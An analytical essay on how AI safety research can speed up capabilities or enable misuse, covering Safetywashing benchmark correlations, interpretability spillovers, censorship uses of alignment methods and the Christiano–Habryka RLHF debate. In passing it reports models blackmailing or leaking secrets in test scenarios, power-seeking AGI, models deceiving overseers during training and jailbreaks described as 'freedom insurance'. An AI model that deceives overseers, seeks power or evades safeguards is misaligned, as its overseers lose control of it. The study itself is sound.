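People who want organisations to abandon AI can take some encouragement from the fatalistic essay's effect. In these two cases, though, abandoning it would have meant a hiring process that favoured men more and loans that cost minority borrowers more. Campaigners against unequal treatment would have made it worse by succeeding. This doesn't apply to campaigners who object to a system's purpose, since they may want nobody to do the job at all.

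The comparison figures are more encouraging for supporters of repair, because they influenced managers more than either essay did. Cowgill and colleagues recommend comparative arguments to activists who want organisations to adopt algorithms that reduce disparities and improve those that don't. The experiment provides better support for using these arguments to promote adoption than improvement, because no manager could pay for improvements. The comparison could discourage repair if a company decides that an algorithm less biased than its recruiters is good enough.

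Human judgement is sometimes the better alternative. In Arkansas, a new algorithm severely cut the hours of home care that many disabled people received, and nobody in the state government could explain one beneficiary's cut. The beneficiary asked officials to turn the algorithm off and go back to human assessors. Johnson and colleagues note that some owners valued automation because nurses doing these assessments had "too much empathy" to reduce people's care. Critics of companies distrust human discretion in hiring, but here it protected the people being assessed. A court eventually struck the algorithm down.

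## Safety research that also makes AI more capable or easier to misuse

Improving a police face matcher only makes it better at matching faces. Fixing a general-purpose AI model has wider effects, because a model that understands its instructions better will do better at almost any task, including harmful ones. People who want safer AI therefore have reason to worry that safety research could also make models more capable and easier to misuse.

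Safety research can raise two concerns. One is the capability externality, where the research also makes AI more capable and so may bring dangerous systems sooner. The other is dual use, where the research also helps people misuse AI, since an obedient model will also obey a fraudster or a dictator. Research can raise either concern without the other. A filter that blocks forbidden topics doesn't make a model more capable, but a censor could use it. A discovery about how networks store information may lead to faster networks without helping the censor.

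### Judging research by its side effects

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, define the first worry using the example of a researcher who wants to raise a model's score on a safety test. The new model could score better without being otherwise more capable, or it could score better because it is more capable in general. They call the extra general ability in the second case a capabilities externality. They don't count it as good or bad in itself, because a more capable model avoids some accidents but is also more dangerous if people misuse it or lose control of it.

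Safety gains and capability gains are easy to confuse in work on truthfulness. A model may make fewer false statements because it has more knowledge, because its confidence better matches how often it is right (calibration), or because its statements contradict its own beliefs less often (honesty). More knowledge is an ordinary capability gain, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty. Training a model on users' preferences has a similar problem because users prefer smarter assistants, which is why RLHF became the main example in the debate.

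One proposal is for researchers to measure how much a method improves both safety and general ability, such as accuracy at recognising images. Under this proposal, a method counts as safety progress if it improves safety relative to general ability, and cautious researchers should aim for almost no gain in general ability. One example is anomaly detection, which means getting a model to notice inputs unlike those it trained on. More accurate models tend to be better at this, but some methods improve detection without improving accuracy.

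The balance doesn't determine whether research is worth doing. Suppose one method cuts the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points but brings dangerous AI 20 days closer, while another cuts the risk by 0.1 points and doesn't bring it any closer. The second has a perfect balance, but if each lost day adds 0.02 points of risk, as in the earlier invented example, the first still lowers the risk by 1.6 points overall, sixteen times as much as the second.

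It also matters who judges the research. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote a questionnaire for researchers to assess their own papers, and *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) includes a completed one. The paper concedes that the work might speed up AI, but only as any comprehensive model of society might, and concludes that the work helps safety more than it hinders it. That may well be right, but no measurement supports it, and few authors will conclude that their own paper does harm. The questionnaire itself is fairly strict, since it lists "executing clear instructions" and "helpfulness" among the goals of capability research, a category that would then include much of what companies call alignment.

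Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study long-term dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that existing models have plenty of neglected problems, and that other people will improve capabilities without help from safety researchers. Waiting does have a drawback, because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, it is often hard to tell whether findings about weaker systems will hold for stronger ones. That gives safety researchers a reason to want access to the strongest models, but it doesn't give them a reason to make those models stronger.

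### How "Safetywashing" measured the overlap

Two years later, Hendrycks and Mazeika joined a larger team that tried to measure the problem. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of presenting progress in capability as progress in safety. The team asked whether common safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) measure anything that general ability doesn't already predict.

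1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, covering things like mathematics, medical exam questions and common sense, and rescaled the scores so that every test had the same average and spread.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that best separates the models. This one number captured about 71% of the variation, because a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others. They called it the capabilities score.
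3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and again by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed.

Agreement is measured by Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, this is 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and D is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 100% and exactly reversed ones give −100%. With five models, swapping the top two gives 90%.

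For comparison, the mathematics sections of the two main American college entrance tests correlate at 81.5%, and the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 40% as low.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages | 88.8% |
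| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests despite trick prompts | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
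| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that about half the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to capability. These included tests of what a model knows about ethics, but few tests of how it behaves. They warn against relying on that distinction without measuring, because intuition had been a poor guide to which benchmarks were tied to capability.

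Whether a calibration score tracks accuracy can depend on the formula. One common formula is the Brier score, which for yes-or-no questions averages the squared gap between the model's stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better. A model that is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A model that is always 95% confident but is right only 90% of the time is overconfident, yet its score is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.95² = 0.0925. The second model scores much better because it is right more often. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 95.5% across chat models, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 20.1%.

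### What a high correlation proves

If scores on a benchmark closely follow capability, a better score doesn't show whether the developer did any safety work or just trained a larger model. Ren and colleagues give the example of BBQ, a test of social bias. Its designers included questions with clear answers to compare with the ambiguous ones that test for bias. Scores on the clear questions have a 76.8% correlation with capability, but Google DeepMind still reported them as a measure of safety. A company that does this can reassure the public without having fixed anything.

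A high correlation suggests that the property will improve without special effort as models grow, so safety researchers might do more good elsewhere. The property can still be important, just as brakes matter even though expensive cars may have better ones.

The correlation also doesn't show that research on the property speeds up AI. It compares different models, whereas an externality is what happens to one model when a researcher applies a method to it. A method might raise a model's TruthfulQA score without changing its mathematical ability. To find out, researchers have to train the same model with and without the method, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended.

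Ren and colleagues overstate their results when they call alignment theory a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research. Alignment theorists mostly fear rare failures in systems more capable than any of those 26 models. Ren and colleagues themselves say that if such failures persist, current alignment benchmarks don't capture them. The correlations are therefore at least as much evidence against the benchmarks as against the theory. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good either, because one that scored models at random would also have a low correlation.

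Later studies confirm that many safety benchmarks overlap with capability, though the overall pattern is less tidy. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to one another. BBQ's accuracy score, often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model, was more closely related to tests of reasoning than to other tests of bias. One reason is that the correct answer to many BBQ questions is "not answerable", which a model may miss because of prejudice or poor reasoning. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

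Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks scored by a language model resembled one another more than benchmarks on the same topic did. So a strong correlation between a safety test and a capability test may partly reflect a shared scoring method.

Results are different again when models act instead of answering questions. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models choose dangerous options, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general ability. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models as agents and compared the results with their knowledge scores. More knowledgeable models completed more customer service tasks (a correlation of +0.60), but they were also more likely to blackmail or leak secrets in fictional scenarios (−0.44 with avoiding such acts). Extending the second comparison to 40 models shrank the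 correlation to −0.16, which is too weak to establish a relationship.

Another result also shrank. Wang, Han and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two kinds of agent safety across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models. About a quarter of random groups of seven from those 18 would have shown a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The very high correlations in *Safetywashing* are unlikely to be due to chance in which models were tested, but the moderate ones might change a good deal with a different set.

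### Should interpretability researchers publish?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, part by part, how a trained network computes its answers. Safety researchers hope to use it to check what a model is doing instead of trusting its output. But the same understanding may also help engineers build better networks. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, asked whether the findings might advance capabilities faster than alignment. They concluded that there is no general answer, and that researchers should decide case by case how much a result helps each.

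Commenters on the post disagreed about how much caution this calls for. One accepts that people should hold back a result if they strongly suspect it advances capabilities, but sees no reason to think interpretability is especially likely to do so. Another argues that improving a network is easier than understanding it, and that far more people are paid to improve networks, so open publication will mostly benefit that larger group. This commenter suggests invitation-only workshops, but these would also keep the findings from outside safety researchers, who already have the least access.

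The dispute arose from two pieces of research in 2022. Researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, components of a language model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that the word that followed it then will follow it again. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Okafor", for example, an induction head helps the model continue the next "Mrs" with "Okafor". Later that year, another team introduced a network design called H3 (Hungry Hungry Hippos). A standard language model compares every word with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. H3 replaces most of these comparisons with a method whose computation grows much more slowly as texts get longer.

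The H3 paper credits the interpretability research. As quoted in *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, it describes a small model for recalling paired items as "inspired by the construction of" the induction heads paper. The research also had some influence on the design of H3 itself. H3's designers tested earlier networks of this type on two toy tasks, one of them named after induction heads, and found that the networks struggled to recall and compare earlier words. They then designed H3 to do both. The team behind Hyena, a successor to H3, wrote that its work "would not have been possible without" several things, including research on the mechanisms of language models.

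So interpretability research did inform new architectures, but this doesn't show that it made AI arrive sooner. Acknowledgements tend to be generous, and the designers might have found the same weakness another way. According to the case study, neither paper is likely to bring powerful AI much sooner. A commenter on the case study recalled that alarm about H3 on Twitter helped prompt Hobbhahn and Chan's post. The commenter also said that almost all attempts to build extra structure into networks eventually do worse than using more computing power, with a few exceptions such as better ways of giving a model each word's position in the text.

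Some researchers count the same link in the field's favor. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field by saying that long study of attention, the mechanism that compares words with one another, has led to "numerous fundamental improvements". It also calls for methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement. But much of that study was informal troubleshooting by engineers rather than the careful reverse-engineering that safety researchers publish. A fair test of how much safety research adds to capability would trace the design changes that leading models have adopted and count how many began in safety-motivated work. H3 is one case that can be traced, and its benefit to capability was probably small.

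### A model that obeys the wrong people

Research with no capability externality can still be dangerous because of who uses it. In *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025), the same two philosophers who oppose racing to build powerful AI argue that success at alignment carries its own risk of catastrophe. Their subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that surpasses people at virtually all intellectual work. The argument starts as a dilemma:

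1. AGI would be powerful enough to overpower humanity.
2. If AGI is misaligned, it will probably seek power, because power helps with almost any goal, and it may take control from people.
3. If AGI is aligned with a group of people, they can use it to overpower everyone else.
4. So both failing and succeeding at alignment risk a catastrophe.

Critics of premise 2 say that extreme power may not be worth the effort for most goals, or that an AI's behaviour may come from a mix of learned habits rather than the pursuit of a single goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that taking power would require little effort for a sufficiently superior system, and that habits which worked in training may include seeking power. They claim only that the premise is credible.

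Premise 3 depends on whom the AI is aligned with. If its goals took proper account of everyone whose interests matter, nobody would be left outside the group to oppress. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept this and no longer claim that alignment necessarily makes misuse likely. They argue that it does so in practice, because alignment methods work equally well for any set of goals. Constitutional AI, for example, trains a model on feedback that another model generates from written principles. Anthropic's own paper acknowledges that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems", since a developer can change the principles.

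The risk depends on how much access people have to the model. Anyone who can talk to a model can try a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round its safeguards. Retraining the model takes more access, and changing its internal representations directly requires access to the network itself. If a company keeps the model on its own servers, only the company, anyone who controls the company and anyone who steals the model have that access. Publishing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, gives everyone that access.

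Alignment also includes training models to refuse harmful requests, which ought to reduce misuse. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that users keep finding ways around the refusals, that a little further training can remove them, and that a model not trained to be helpful would be much less useful to a criminal. A very capable AI might also resist misuse on its own. But many safety researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct its goals, and a corrigible system would accept a tyrant's corrections too. This conflict seems hard to avoid, because the more firmly an AI refuses bad orders, the harder it is to fix if its idea of a bad order is wrong.

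Dynamic alignment raises a similar problem. A statically aligned system is aligned with its owner's current goals, while a dynamically aligned one stays aligned as those goals change. Someone plotting to seize power would prefer dynamic alignment, because a long plot needs revising. But ordinary users would want it too, since a system with fixed goals gradually becomes misaligned as they change their minds.

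Companies train models to follow instructions in order to sell them, so commercial work would already make misuse easier without alignment research. The argument therefore depends on how much easier alignment research makes misuse than commercial work alone would. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't estimate this, and call the matter "necessarily speculative". Their argument is most convincing when the alternative is AI that nobody can steer, which would be nearly useless to a dictator.

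Großmann (2026) adds in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that many AI systems, each faithfully serving its own users, may together cause harm that nobody intends, as traders can cause a market crash. If so, even perfect alignment with well-meaning people would leave some dangers for political institutions to deal with.

### The censor's toolkit

The misuse of AGI is hypothetical, but governments already use alignment methods for censorship. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, match the main ways of controlling a language model with the ways a government or company can abuse them:

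| Method | Benign use | Reported use for political control |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Removing personal details and unsafe content | Chinese companies filter out "problematic" material by keyword |
| Training after word prediction | Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests | China's regulator requires 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half concerning ideology and criticism of the Communist Party |
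| Hidden instructions and output filters | Setting a chatbot's role and blocking harmful replies | Elon Musk's company altered Grok's instructions to match his political views |

Filtering the training data changes what a model knows, but the developer has to retrain the model from scratch. Rewriting the model's hidden instructions takes only minutes, but it doesn't change what the model knows.

The methods can also affect people the censor never meant to reach. Ball and Hackemann cite research showing that Western models give censored answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, apparently because state censors have already filtered so much of the available text in that script. The models' developers may not have intended or even noticed this.

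These cases show that alignment methods are useful to censors, but they are weaker evidence that alignment researchers made censorship possible. China blocked websites and filtered search results long before chatbots existed, and a government can ban foreign models, as Ball and Hackemann acknowledge. Keyword lists also draw little on research into human values. The Grok case better supports the claim that improved methods would help people control a model's politics. One instruction told the model to be more "politically incorrect", and it went on to praise Hitler. With a more precise method, the company could have shifted the model's politics without international embarrassment, and fewer people would have noticed.

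Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue. They point to reported suicides linked to badly aligned chatbots and to the help that an unguarded model could give criminals, and they expect the stakes to rise as AI acts more independently. They recommend independent audits, tests that reveal what a model suppresses, competition between providers, and teaching the public to expect manipulation. These measures would work best in democracies, because people in an authoritarian state could learn from a censorship test that their chatbot is hiding something and still have no other chatbot to use.

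They also describe a libertarian case for stopping. Microsoft doesn't check Word documents for dangerous content, so perhaps AI companies shouldn't check what adults ask a chatbot. On this view jailbreaks are a "freedom insurance", comparable to the private networks people use to get round internet censorship. The comparison with Word is weak, because Word can't supply expertise that its user lacks. But the point about jailbreaks is awkward for safety researchers. Resistance to jailbreaks had a low correlation with capability in *Safetywashing*, so work on it looks like good safety research by that measure. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also favour such work, because it doesn't steer a model towards new goals. Yet in a censored model it would remove the user's last way to get true answers, so research can pass every test for capability externalities and still help a censor.

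### Developing the safeguards first

Changing the order in which technologies arrive is one middle course between stopping safety research and doing all of it. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against dangers from other technologies. *Differential Technology Development* (2022), by Jonas Sandbrink and co-authors, develops the idea further and distinguishes among technologies that make a risky technology safer, technologies that defend against it from outside, and substitutes that provide similar benefits with less risk. For a dangerous virus that researchers might create in a laboratory, the first could be better containment, the second a vaccine that works against many viruses, and the third a way to do the same research on a harmless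 virus.

Hendrycks and Mazeika apply the same principle when they ask safety researchers to improve safety relative to capability. This is a more useful test of a project than whether it advances AI at all. A method that advances AI slightly may still be worth having if it brings safeguards much earlier.

The principle requires people to predict whether a technology will protect people or endanger them, which can be difficult. Großmann imagines an AI that helps a drug company improve how one protein binds to another. The work is harmless until someone discovers a new pathogen that relies on a closely related bond. Jailbreak resistance is also hard to classify, because it protects people from criminals but exposes them to censors. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think social measures are less likely to have mixed effects. External risk assessments, liability for harm and slower competition would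 plausibly reduce the danger of AI takeover without making misuse easier.

### Leaving out a dangerous skill

Another middle course is to build a general model but refuse to give it one dangerous skill. A developer can try this by removing material about cyberattacks, for instance, from the training data. In an invented example, a company's old model completes 40% of the tasks on a hacking test. Its new model would complete 88% if trained on all the data, but completes 76% when the company removes the cyberattack material before training.

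With the filter, the new model fails 24% of the tasks instead of 12%. But without the filter, its score would have been 48 points higher than the old model's, and the filter cancels only 12 of those points. The new model is less dangerous than it might have been, but general progress still makes it more dangerous than the old one, so anyone worried about hacking would be safer with the old model.

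The results in *Safetywashing* suggest that real filters could easily fall behind general progress in this way. More capable models also tended to know more that is useful for cyberattacks, with a correlation of −86% between the capabilities score and the score for lacking such knowledge. Breaking into a computer draws on the same understanding of software as writing or repairing a program, and developers will usually want to keep that skill. Removing everything useful to a hacker would leave a model of little use to programmers. Some other dangerous knowledge may be easier to separate. A model can probably help with most office work without knowing how to grow a dangerous virus.

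Filtering the data has one clear advantage over training a model to refuse, which is that a jailbreak can't extract knowledge the model never acquired. Users can still supply missing facts in a prompt, and anyone with the weights can train the model on the missing material. If the developer publishes the weights, the filter therefore makes a hacker's work harder but doesn't prevent it. A useful test would measure how much extra training restores the hacking score the model would have had without the filter. If a few hours on rented computers is enough, the filter mainly protects people from attackers who won't make that effort.

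The method is also dual-use, and it may work better for censors than for safety researchers. Ball and Hackemann note that simple keyword filters are good at removing specific facts and historical events, while broader concepts need more sophisticated methods. A filter could keep a model from learning that soldiers killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, because the model can't infer this from ordinary Chinese history. Knowledge of hacking is harder to remove because a model can infer a good deal of it from ordinary programming.

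## Did RLHF speed up AI?

People who feared dangerous AI developed RLHF, and companies then used it to build chatbots that millions of people wanted. The debate about this capability externality is over how much sooner investment, competitors and powerful systems arrived because safety researchers built the method when they did, and whether the research was worth the lost time. Hardly anyone in the debate thinks language models would have stayed in the laboratory without RLHF.

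### From a backflip to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work, first wrote about the idea in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an advanced AI was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the results, and to train it to take actions they rated highly. He expected simple versions to have problems, because people misjudge consequences and a system might behave well in training until it was powerful enough to turn on its overseers. Christiano hoped to deal with these problems later, for instance by giving the human judges AI assistants. But most researchers he spoke to thought even the simple version would take an impractical amount of human time, so they weren't interested in its deeper flaws.

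Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and led alignment research there, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). He considered testing RLHF with simulated ratings, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which was closer to what they wanted. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make.

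Language models took longer. A prototype in mid-2017 didn't look promising enough to expand. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, built a larger team that completed its first RLHF project on a language model in 2019. Irving then left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over. In 2020 the team used RLHF to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters to summarise online posts, and raters preferred its summaries to those of a model ten times the size that had only imitated human examples. Some of the team began turning the method into a product, which led to InstructGPT in 2022.

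Raters preferred even a small InstructGPT model to the far larger GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues reported that RLHF on the largest model took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. A company that can make its product much more useful with so little extra computing power has an obvious reason to do it, whether or not it cares about safety.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It trained ChatGPT much as it had trained InstructGPT, but started from a stronger model than GPT-3 and offered ChatGPT free in a chat window. The bank UBS estimated that 100 million people used ChatGPT in January 2023, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application its analysts could recall.

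### Christiano's defence

Early in 2023, Christiano published a defence of his work on RLHF, arguing in part that it had done little to speed up AI. He said companies could get nearly as far with imitation learning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, and could fix many obvious problems with cruder tricks. As RLHF became more valuable, it became more certain that somebody would develop it for profit. Safety researchers are a small share of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so Christiano thought their accidental contribution to progress should usually be small.

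Christiano also doubted that holding RLHF back would have gained much useful time. He thought people would have underestimated language models for longer and then caught up abruptly, an effect AI researchers call an overhang. He preferred that the first truly transformative system cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because a company that starts from low spending can still increase it very quickly. He also expected most useful safety work to happen when researchers could study systems close to being dangerous, so he valued extra time at that stage more than extra time in 2023.

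Christiano compared avoiding RLHF to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones. That might make sense for someone whose only aim is lower taxes, but it is a bad way to reduce the harm taxes do. Nabil Hassein's argument against making face recognition work on Black faces has the same structure, but Hassein could answer that he wants less face recognition, just as the tax opponent wants lower taxes. A safety researcher who wants companies to stop building powerful AI could defend avoiding RLHF in the same way. The analogy works only against people who want the technology to arrive eventually and go well.

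In Christiano's account, the benefits of RLHF come from doing the basics first. Nobody would take much interest in its failures while models were still failing in simpler ways, and researchers would learn more from building it than from arguing about how it might fail. More ambitious methods, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, also use many of the same parts as RLHF.

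Some critics worried that RLHF would cover up problems by making a model's behaviour look good, a version of the legitimation argument. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without it, or deliberately train with a weak judge and have a stronger one check the results. He also thought companies would have hidden the same superficial problems some other way. He took more seriously the objection that training on human judgements can't work at all for very advanced systems. He accepted that if this were true, most of the benefits he claimed wouldn't be real.

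### Habryka's reply

Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit that supports AI safety researchers, found the claim about profits baffling so soon after ChatGPT's release. He saw RLHF as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Earlier chatbots had embarrassed their makers by saying offensive things, and RLHF gave companies finer control over what chatbots said than a collection of good examples could. On this view, RLHF removed the main obstacle to selling language models.

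Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, partly because it started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He credited RLHF with at least half of that effect. He also pointed out that in the time since GPT-3, which he put at a year and a half, no other capability-focused lab had set up RLHF except Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. The gap was nearly two and a half years, which makes his point slightly stronger.

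Christiano answered that ChatGPT differed from GPT-3 in several other ways. OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to users, made it easy for anyone to try, and built it on a much better model. The public hadn't noticed how good language models had become, and GPT-4's release would have shown them a few months later if ChatGPT hadn't. He thought that a version trained only on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect.

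### Turning $10 billion into weeks

At first Christiano called the $10 billion figure unreasonable. He complained that if one credited every important event in AI with an effect of that size, the effects would add up to far more than the actual changes in investment. Habryka then showed how he got there:

1. Total investment in AI in 2023, including spending inside companies such as Google, would be $200 billion to $500 billion.
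2. It varies from year to year by about half.
3. About half of that variation depends on which products succeed, which leaves $50 billion to $125 billion for products to explain.
4. ChatGPT, as by far the biggest AI product of recent years, could easily account for 8% to 20% of that, or $10 billion.

Every number here is a guess, and another participant thought the total was much too high. That participant estimated that if four large companies each spent $50 billion, each would be paying for about 55,000 people to work on AI, out of a total workforce of 100,000 to 200,000.

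Christiano had been thinking of a narrower kind of investment than Habryka. Once he realized this, he was probably happy to accept an increase of 2% to 5%. He also withdrew part of his complaint about effects adding up, because independent causes partly cancel out. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, that variation could come from 100 independent causes that each move it by $10 billion.

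Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about how much ChatGPT's release had sped up AI. Christiano guessed that it brought powerful AI 1 to 4 weeks closer. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the money ChatGPT drew in would go more directly into building powerful general systems than most AI spending does, and because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

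| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra AI investment due to ChatGPT | 2% to 5% of one year's total | About $10 billion |
| How much sooner ChatGPT brought powerful AI | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
| RLHF's part in ChatGPT's success | Modest | At least half |

The number of weeks is for ChatGPT as a whole, so RLHF's share is smaller. That share would be at least four to eight weeks on Habryka's figures. Christiano made what he called a wild guess that all his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI a few days closer. He placed himself among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, but outside the top 10.

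Neither man could check his figures against a world without ChatGPT. Even Microsoft's new investment in OpenAI, which newspapers put at $10 billion, may not have resulted from ChatGPT's release. Microsoft announced it two months afterward, but the two companies had reportedly been negotiating since before the release.

### Models with and without RLHF

The two men disagreed most sharply about whether imitation could have replaced RLHF. One piece of evidence came from comparing two OpenAI models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised learning, apparently on answers that human reviewers had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model, as in InstructGPT. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest advantage for text-davinci-003. Another participant had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in small imitation games and ChatGPT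 clearly better from the first day.

OpenAI may have trained the two models on different data, which could account for some of the differences between them. Reviewers' ratings had shaped both models, so the comparison isolates at most the effect of reinforcement learning, not of human feedback in general. OpenAI also released text-davinci-003 only days before ChatGPT, which left no time to see how customers would respond to RLHF without the free chat interface.

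Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known internally as Sydney, seemed to offer a better test. In February 2023 it began insulting and threatening users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka thought this showed that RLHF made the difference between a product that a company can sell and one that it can't. Christiano replied that Microsoft had probably just done the supervised training badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models trained without RLHF did not.

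Sydney is weak evidence for either side. It ran on an early version of GPT-4, a different model from ChatGPT's, and could search the web, where users planted text to provoke it. Outsiders could only guess how Microsoft had trained it. But the episode shows a problem with Christiano's evidence. Two models' average answers may differ only modestly even if one model behaves far worse when users try to provoke it, and a large company may care most about the worst answers. Microsoft first responded with one of the cruder tricks Christiano had in mind, limiting conversations to five exchanges. This mostly worked but made the chatbot less useful.

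Later research also points both ways. For *LIMA* (Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a team led by Meta trained a model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no human ratings. People judged its answers to be at least as good as text-davinci-003's 65% of the time. This supports Christiano's argument, although the two models started from different base models. But two months later, Meta's researchers wrote in their paper on Llama 2 that many of them had at first preferred written examples, and that reinforcement learning had proved highly effective, partly because it saved time and money. Picking the better of two answers is easier than writing a better one.

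The timing of other labs' work is hard to interpret. DeepMind built a chatbot with RLHF, called Sparrow, before ChatGPT came out, but this may not have been an independent discovery, because Irving, one of the project's senior researchers, had come from OpenAI. Google had no such connection and found a substitute, training its LaMDA chatbot on human ratings without reinforcement learning, but it hadn't released LaMDA widely. Meta and many others adopted RLHF in 2023, when they could see that it had worked for OpenAI, so their adoption shows how useful they thought it was but is little evidence of when they would have found it on their own.

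### If RLHF was inevitable

Another participant argued to Christiano that his work on RLHF either made no difference, because others would have developed it anyway, or was harmful, because it gave companies a method they would otherwise have lacked for making AI more capable.

Christiano rejected both halves of the dilemma. He said that most research only brings forward something that would have happened eventually, and that doing it sooner or differently still matters. By the dilemma's logic, the people who scaled up language models didn't affect AI progress either, since somebody else would have done it. And if RLHF wasn't inevitable, its harm still has to be weighed against its benefits.

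Christiano's reply is right, but it applies to the harm as much as to the benefit. If his team brought RLHF forward by two years, it brought forward commercial use as well as safety research. The work did more good than harm only if those two years were worth more to safety than to business. Christiano thought they were, because his team did the work before RLHF mattered much commercially and left others a cleaner method than they might have found in a hurry.

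The counterargument he found most convincing was that safety researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that suited small models. Most of the research that was supposed to build on RLHF didn't work well on models the size of GPT-3. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with much smaller models, and was wrong about the size by a factor of about 100. If this argument is right, the early years of work on RLHF produced less of the benefit that was meant to justify them.

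Other safety researchers have tried to separate the useful part of this work from the rest. One argued that reducing the number of human ratings RLHF needs probably helps alignment but may also boost capabilities, so people who do such work should keep it private or at least not advertise it. The same researcher strongly favoured work on schemes that use RLHF as a component, such as having AI help human judges. Christiano's view is similar, since he counts progress on RLHF as alignment progress only if it addresses a failure that matters.

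### What the weeks cost

Under the break-even rule, a method is worth using if it reduces risk by more than the lost preparation would have. Suppose a year of preparation lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. Losing one week then adds about 0.02 points of risk, and losing four weeks adds about 0.08. Habryka's figure of 16 weeks would add about 0.3 points, and Christiano's figure of a few days would add about 0.01.

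At that rate, RLHF research wouldn't have to achieve much to justify itself. But a year of preparation may be worth far more. In Gan's main scenario, a month's delay is worth about two points, so four weeks would be worth nearly two points and 16 weeks more than seven. Gan's month comes just before AI surpasses human scientists, whereas ChatGPT probably moved the whole schedule earlier, so that most of the weeks lost came from the quieter years before that final stretch. The right value for a lost week is probably somewhere between the two rates, and the difference between those rates is larger than the difference between Christiano's and Habryka's estimates of the weeks lost.

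Nobody in the exchange estimated how much RLHF research has reduced the risk. Without that estimate, they could agree on the number of weeks and still not know whether the work was worthwhile.

The rule also leaves out Habryka's main worry, that ChatGPT had drawn more companies into the race. He expected regulation to be harder with both Google and Microsoft committed to AI, and he thought they were less careful than the labs that had been leading. Another participant replied that very large companies sometimes welcome regulation because they can afford to comply and smaller rivals can't.

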